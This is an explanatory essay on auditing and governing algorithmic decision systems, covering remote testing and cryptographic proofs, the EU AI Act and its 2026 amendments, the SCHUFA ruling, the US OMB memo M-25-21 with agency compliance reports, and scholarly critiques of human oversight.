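Software can help outsiders examine a program while its code stays secret. In one method, the company keeps the program on its own computers, and an examiner sends it test cases and gets back the results without seeing the code. For a DNA program, the test cases could be thousands of DNA mixtures from known people. Cybergenetics already lets people test its DNA program, TrueAllele, online, although an examiner would also need to know that the online version is the one used in the case.

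A digital fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single line of the program changes the fingerprint. If a laboratory recorded the fingerprint of its software with every report, an examiner could later confirm that the program under test was the one the laboratory had used. The laboratory would also have to record the software's settings.

Cryptography can go further with zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party proves that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company could publish a fingerprint of its scoring program in advance, then prove that this program produced a particular teacher's score from her data. In 2017 Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using such proofs to hold organisations to account for automated decisions. The proofs would have shown Houston's teachers that the company had applied the same rules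 to everyone, but not that the rules were sensible or the list of pupils correct. The calculations can also be very slow for large programs.

Remote testing can also reveal the secret it is meant to protect. If a credit score adds up 15 weighted inputs, someone who can choose the inputs freely can work out the whole formula from 16 results, one for a baseline applicant and one for each input changed in turn. A company can limit this by approving examiners, capping the number of tests or returning only summary figures, such as the error rate for each group. But a company that can veto individual tests can block those that might embarrass it, so a court or regulator should settle disputes about them. Some regulators can also demand the code.

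### What source code can't reveal about a trained model

TrueAllele's programmers wrote its rules, so an expert can look for mistakes in them. Most newer systems learn their rules from data. Their source code describes how the model learns and turns an input into an output, but the rules are in its parameters, the numbers set during training. Rotterdam's welfare model had 500 decision trees, but the code for running them is generic, so another city could use the same code with its own records and flag quite different people.

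Even with the parameters, examiners may be unable to explain a decision. Someone can follow a small decision tree by hand, but a large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can work out a rule by reading them. Examiners have to test how the model behaves, as the journalists did in Rotterdam. They may also need the training data, because a model that has learned from biased decisions can reproduce the bias even if its code has no errors.

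*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that government systems be able to reproduce any decision someone challenges. Agencies should keep records of each version, its parameters and its training data. A defence lawyer in Caneiro's case showed why this is useful by running STRmix in court with the same data and settings as an earlier test and getting identical results, even though the software relies on random simulation.

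For a language model, an agency would also have to keep the exact instructions and documents the model received and any settings that add randomness to its answers. Many agencies will use a model that runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier may replace it within months. An agency that wants to be able to defend its decisions if they are challenged should require the supplier to keep the old version until the appeal deadline has passed.

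## Binding rules: the EU AI Act and the US memo on high-impact AI

In most of the cases so far, people got a safeguard because a court ordered it, a city chose it or a company agreed to it. Two sets of rules make versions of these safeguards a standing requirement. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers companies and public bodies in Europe, as well as foreign suppliers whose systems are used there. M-25-21, a memo from the US president's budget office, has covered federal agencies since April 2025. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, and some agencies missed the memo's deadline.

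### Which systems the Act covers, and when

The Act puts most of its duties on the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The current list of high-risk uses is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. The list covers most of the Blueprint's sensitive domains, including school admissions, recruitment, public benefits, credit scores, policing and the courts. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk, and this probably includes a sepsis alarm.

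The Act might not cover some of the software in the earlier cases. It defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output, so a fixed points score such as the PSA may fall outside it. For life and health insurance, the high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment, but it doesn't clearly cover a private insurer's decision to stop paying for care. A provider can also decide that its own system is not high-risk even though it is on the list. Regulators can overrule that decision if they notice it, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

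In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendments took effect three days after publication on 24 July.

| High-risk systems | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
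| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. An employer could start using a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep it for years without the Act's high-risk duties applying.

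The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. A provider that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

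Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus did not fix this. Postponing the duties was reasonable while providers had no standards to follow, but it means they do not protect someone whom a hiring system rejects in 2026.

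### A purpose that the provider writes

The Act's nearest equivalent to narrow scoping is the "intended purpose". This is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Including sales material is a good idea because a company that advertises a sepsis alarm for every ward can't later tell a regulator that it was only meant for the emergency department.

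Several other duties refer back to this purpose. The provider's data must be relevant to it, and deployers must ensure the same of any input data they control. Rotterdam would have struggled to show that a caseworker's remark about make-up was relevant to whether someone was being overpaid benefits.

However, the Act doesn't limit how broad a purpose can be, and Rotterdam's purpose would probably have qualified. Relevance is also a weaker test than necessity. The number of times someone has moved house is relevant to a welfare claim, but a city may be able to do without it. Europeans have to rely on the GDPR for the stricter test, since it limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose.

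### Data suited to the setting

The European Commission's *Article 10* page sets out the amended rules on data. A provider must examine where its data came from, what they are supposed to measure, which biases they may contain and what is missing. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the deployer will use the system. They must also reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the deployer will use it, as far as the intended purpose requires.

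These duties address faults in the Dutch models. Rotterdam's training data included far too few young people, and Amsterdam's had a much larger share of cases worth investigating than the city's ordinary applications did.

But representative data do not replace local validation. A company could have excellent data from many hospitals and still not know what threshold the next one needs, as the tests of Epic's new sepsis alarm showed. The Act requires a deployer to monitor the system in use and suspend it if it may present a risk, so a hospital that does no more than this will discover a bad threshold only after using the system on its patients.

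The Omnibus also moved the rule on sensitive data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The original rule let providers use data such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions and only if other data wouldn't do. Amsterdam tested its model for bias by nationality and sex, which aren't among the GDPR's specially protected categories. A city that wanted to test by ethnicity would need a rule like this one.

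### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the Act's rules on human oversight, which are mostly about design. The provider must build a system that people can oversee effectively, and include the necessary controls or tell the deployer which measures to take. The provider must also enable the person overseeing the system to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". In earlier cases, being unable to do each of these caused trouble or could have.

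| The person must be able to | How this can fail |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions | Rotterdam did not know what the language code 0 meant |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew their model discriminated and followed it as often as a fair one |
| Interpret the output correctly | Judges mistook hypothetical changes in a PSA report for real ones |
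| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Polish employment advisers had this power, but some managers discouraged them from using it |
| Interrupt the system, for instance with a stop button | A recruiter who sees one file at a time can't notice a bias that appears only in the totals |

The wording on automation bias is particularly weak, because a person can be aware of the bias and still have it. The article does not require the provider to measure how often trained users catch the system's mistakes. A provider that supplied a clear manual, a warning about over-reliance and an override button could argue that it had complied, even if reviewers approved every wrong output.

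Deployers have their own duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. This comes close to defining human consideration, but it does not mention the time a reviewer needs. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with two minutes per case lacks the necessary support, but nobody has tested that argument.

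Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system on the Act's list is used to help make decisions about them, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is short for anyone who wants to challenge a decision. Gene Lokken's insurer stopped paying for his care in 2022, and the lawsuit began in November 2023. A company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them by then.

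### Two people to confirm a face match

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing a face on video with a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it.

Robert Williams's mistaken arrest shows what this rule should prevent. In 2018 a man stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched a photo database for the face in the shop's video, and an examiner passed on Williams's old driving-licence photo as a lead. A security contractor, who had seen only the video, then picked Williams out of a set of six photos. In January 2020 police arrested him in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, announced a settlement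 in 2024 that bars Detroit's police from arresting anyone based solely on a face match or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

Two people had thus identified Williams before the arrest. The contractor lacked the training the Act requires, but a better-trained second checker might have made the same mistake. The software looks for the most similar face in a very large database, so the wrong man may look very like the right one.

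Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm 30 out of 100 false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only nine. But if the 30 are lookalikes who would fool almost anyone, both checkers will confirm nearly all 30, and the second check will catch almost none of the first checker's mistakes. Detroit's rule is better in this respect because it makes police look for evidence other than the face.

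The Act also lets EU or national law exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person check if that law treats the check as disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems. Police still need permission from a court or a similar authority to search recorded images for a suspect, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need permission to make an initial identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, which describes the Detroit search fairly well. They also must not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the match, although Detroit's officers could have replied that they had the contractor's identification as well.

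### Source code as a last resort

The Act gives regulators, rather than the people a system is used to judge, access to confidential material. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give regulators full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it. Regulators can see the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and other tests and audits have been exhausted or "proved insufficient".

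This order makes sense for most systems, because reading code is slow and a trained model's code shows little about how it makes decisions. But New York's DNA program had a function that its validation studies did not reveal. A regulator with the same documents and studies might have found them sufficient and never asked for the code. A sensible regulator would treat a serious dispute about whether the program follows its published method as a reason to read the code.

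Under the confidentiality rules in Article 78, regulators may request only the information they strictly need, must protect it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), companies' trade secrecy claims can make the Act harder to enforce. Such claims have less support in the text than those US defendants have often faced, because Article 78 mainly restricts what regulators may reveal, not what they may see.

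Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, now request documents through the market regulator. They can ask it to organise a test if the documents don't show whether a system discriminates. When police or immigration authorities build a system themselves, the documents stay on their premises, and only regulators' staff with security clearance can see them.

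Corey Pickett would have gained little from these rules. A defendant in his position could complain to a regulator, but he would still need a court order to have his own expert examine the code.

### When a score is the decision

In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but even then a person can usually demand that a human intervene.

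In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected a defence that companies selling scores had been able to use for years, that they didn't make decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a debt. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at their score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, said the rest was a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

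The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank could point to an employee who had signed the refusal but couldn't explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

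Asking how strongly a decision relied on software is a much better test than asking whether a person signed it. In the Lokken case, UnitedHealth says the question is whether its software acted "in place of" doctors. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, a court would ask how strongly the doctors relied on the software's forecast.

The ruling doesn't specify how much reliance is enough, and agreement with a score is a poor measure of reliance. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in about 75% of cases when the judge saw them and about 70% when the judge didn't. Measuring reliance therefore requires knowing how people decide without the score.

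### The US memo and its principal-basis test

The US has no comparable general law, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can give orders to federal agencies. In memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles. The memo also set minimum practices for "high-impact AI".

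Under the US memo, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. The memo's health examples, quoted in Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does Not What It Says*, include diagnosis, treatment and the "allocation of care in the context of public insurance".

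The last of these appears to cover Medicare's WISeR pilot, since the memo extends to AI that others use on an agency's behalf. CMS could argue that a clinician's judgement is the principal basis for every refusal. The memo doesn't settle how to tell whether that is true, so an agency whose reviewer approves the AI's outputs without scrutiny could claim that its AI isn't high-impact. The SCHUFA test is harder to avoid this way, because heavy reliance on a score is enough to meet it.

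Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Afterwards, it must monitor the system for harm, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight and suitable fail-safes, offer appeals and collect feedback from users. It had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put these practices in place for existing systems. An agency that can't reduce the risks properly must stop using the system.

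An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if it would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that agencies must publish their waivers with a justification. Some agencies are stricter. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination, according to the National Law Review.

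The memo is weaker on the other safeguards. Agencies must share code written for them with the rest of the government and, where practicable, publish it, unless a contract forbids this. A supplier can keep its code secret by negotiating such a contract. The memo also excludes AI in national security systems and states that it creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a benefit can't sue an agency for skipping the tests.

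### What agencies reported

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI and to report any waivers. These inventories are the best public evidence of compliance. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what journalists found when the risk management deadline passed and they asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their inventories.

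| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on all the practices for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Said it complied, and listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses |
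| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for another |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

Veterans Affairs shows that a large agency can at least complete the paperwork, including for AI that reads breast scans. The other agencies in the table did less well. The public couldn't check what Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, had done about some of the government's most consequential AI. Homeland Security officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop this was no excuse,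 since everyone knew the deadline was coming.

An agency can have good reason to reclassify a use. The Energy Department's two uses were Microsoft's general office assistant and a tool for building similar assistants, which would rarely be the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But when reclassifying a use removes every duty, someone outside the agency should check the change. FedScoop had earlier found that agencies differed in how carefully they decided which uses were high-impact.

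Few agencies were using waivers, according to FedScoop. One was the Energy Department, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although it didn't class the tool as high-impact. The small number of waivers is a poor measure of compliance, because an agency doesn't need one if it reclassifies a system or publishes nothing.

Even a complete inventory contains only what the agency reports about itself. Under "human oversight", an agency can describe a training course and a named reviewer, but readers can't tell from this how many errors the reviewer catches.

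### What changed from the 2024 memo

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. The earlier memo had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* says the new one merges them. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the new memo also kept the chief AI officers, the agencies' AI governance boards and the inventories. Testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and appeals remain in some form.

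The largest losses are in protections for people's rights. For AI that affected rights, the 2024 memo required agencies to check for and reduce discrimination, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and let them opt for a human instead where practicable. M-25-21 has no equivalent list. The most serious omission is the duty to notify people, because appeals are much less useful to someone who doesn't know that software was involved.

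The new memo also gave agencies 16 months beyond their original deadline of December 2024. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies had in effect been working on these practices since March 2024, and called it "pretty concerning" that some still struggled to report progress.

Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, aptly describes the two memos as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures that organisations can carry out. So many of the practices survived under a president with very different views on AI that officials seem to have found them workable. But one administration replaced the other's memo with a single document, and a later one can do the same.

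### Green's two objections

Both regimes rely heavily on human oversight. Ben Green criticised such reliance in a study of 41 policies, published in *Computer Law & Security Review* in 2022. Better drafting would not answer either of his two main objections.

His first point is that people can't do what the rules require. Giving staff discretion doesn't help if they override the system at the wrong moments. Policies that require "meaningful" oversight often rely on explanations of the output, but experiments have found that explanations can make people trust an algorithm more whether or not it is right. The approach is also somewhat circular, since governments often adopt algorithms because they think officials are inconsistent or biased, then rely on the same officials to correct the algorithms.

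The second objection is that oversight rules make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency that would struggle to defend a tool on its merits can say that a person makes the final decision. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin court knew about COMPAS's faults but let judges keep using it, partly because they could disregard the score.

Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would therefore have to justify it to Green's standard and prove that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this evidence, and a democratic body would have to approve the plan. Under these rules, Amsterdam's elected councillors would have voted on Smart Check before the pilot, instead of learning of it in the month the pilot was due to start.

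An agency could produce this kind of proof by giving its staff past cases in which it has planted 100 wrong recommendations among many correct ones. If staff caught 80 of the wrong ones, their true detection rate would probably lie between 72% and 88%. The agency would also have to count how many correct recommendations they overturned, because a reviewer could catch every mistake by rejecting everything.

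Green's proposal has weaknesses too. Staff who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so an agency would have to repeat the test during normal work. A vote offers limited protection to an unpopular minority, and a council under pressure to cut welfare fraud might approve a model that wrongly flags migrants. Waiting for proof also leaves existing practice in place, which in Amsterdam meant relying on caseworkers who had their own biases.

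### Replies and later proposals

One reply is that people do more than correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other roles, such as justifying a decision, taking responsibility for it, protecting the dignity of the person concerned and slowing the process down. They want lawmakers to say which role they intend and to create the conditions for it. A nurse who explains a refusal and listens to the patient may be worth having even if she never improves on the software's decisions. But this reply doesn't answer Green's second objection. If someone is there to protect dignity, the agency can't also present them as protection against a faulty model.

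Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are unreliable and may lack competence or have bad incentives. He proposes treating them as democracies treat officials, with limits and checks that assume some will fail. His principles include collective decisions, fixed terms of office and a duty to give reasons. He also criticises the AI Act for offering little guidance on how to make oversight effective.

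Sarah Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, enough self-control to act on that understanding, and the right intentions. Article 14 mostly covers power and understanding. It doesn't address intentions, which matter when the reviewer's employer earns money from each refusal that stands, as in WISeR.

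The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist is the most practical of these proposals. It includes workload caps, analysis of overrides and occasional tests without the machine. These would produce much of the evidence Green wants, but only after the system is in use.

The court results also count against the strong version of Green's first objection. In Dane County, the judge imposed less needless bail than would have resulted from following the score alone, probably in part because the judge had information that the score didn't include. People can sometimes provide useful oversight, which is a reason to measure it in each setting rather than assume that it works or that it can't.

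### What deployers still decide

Neither regime requires that measurement. A European deployer chooses who oversees the system, how many cases each person handles and when an override needs a second opinion. As passed in 2024, the AI Act makes many public bodies describe their oversight in an assessment before first use, but that description doesn't show how well the oversight works. US agencies decide which of their systems are high-impact, how good a test result has to be and which official may accept the remaining risk. The state insurance laws have the same gap, since they require a clinician but set no minimum time.

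Suppose a benefits office assigns one officer 240 flagged files a day, which leaves her two minutes for each. She has taken the training course, knows about automation bias and can override any recommendation. Under the AI Act, the office could claim to have met its duty unless a regulator decided that "necessary support" includes time. A US agency with the same officer could truthfully fill in every field of its inventory.

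The unfinished European standards could close part of this gap by requiring each provider to report how many planted errors trained users caught and how long they spent on each case. A deployer that gave its staff a quarter of that time would then have to explain why it expected the same results.
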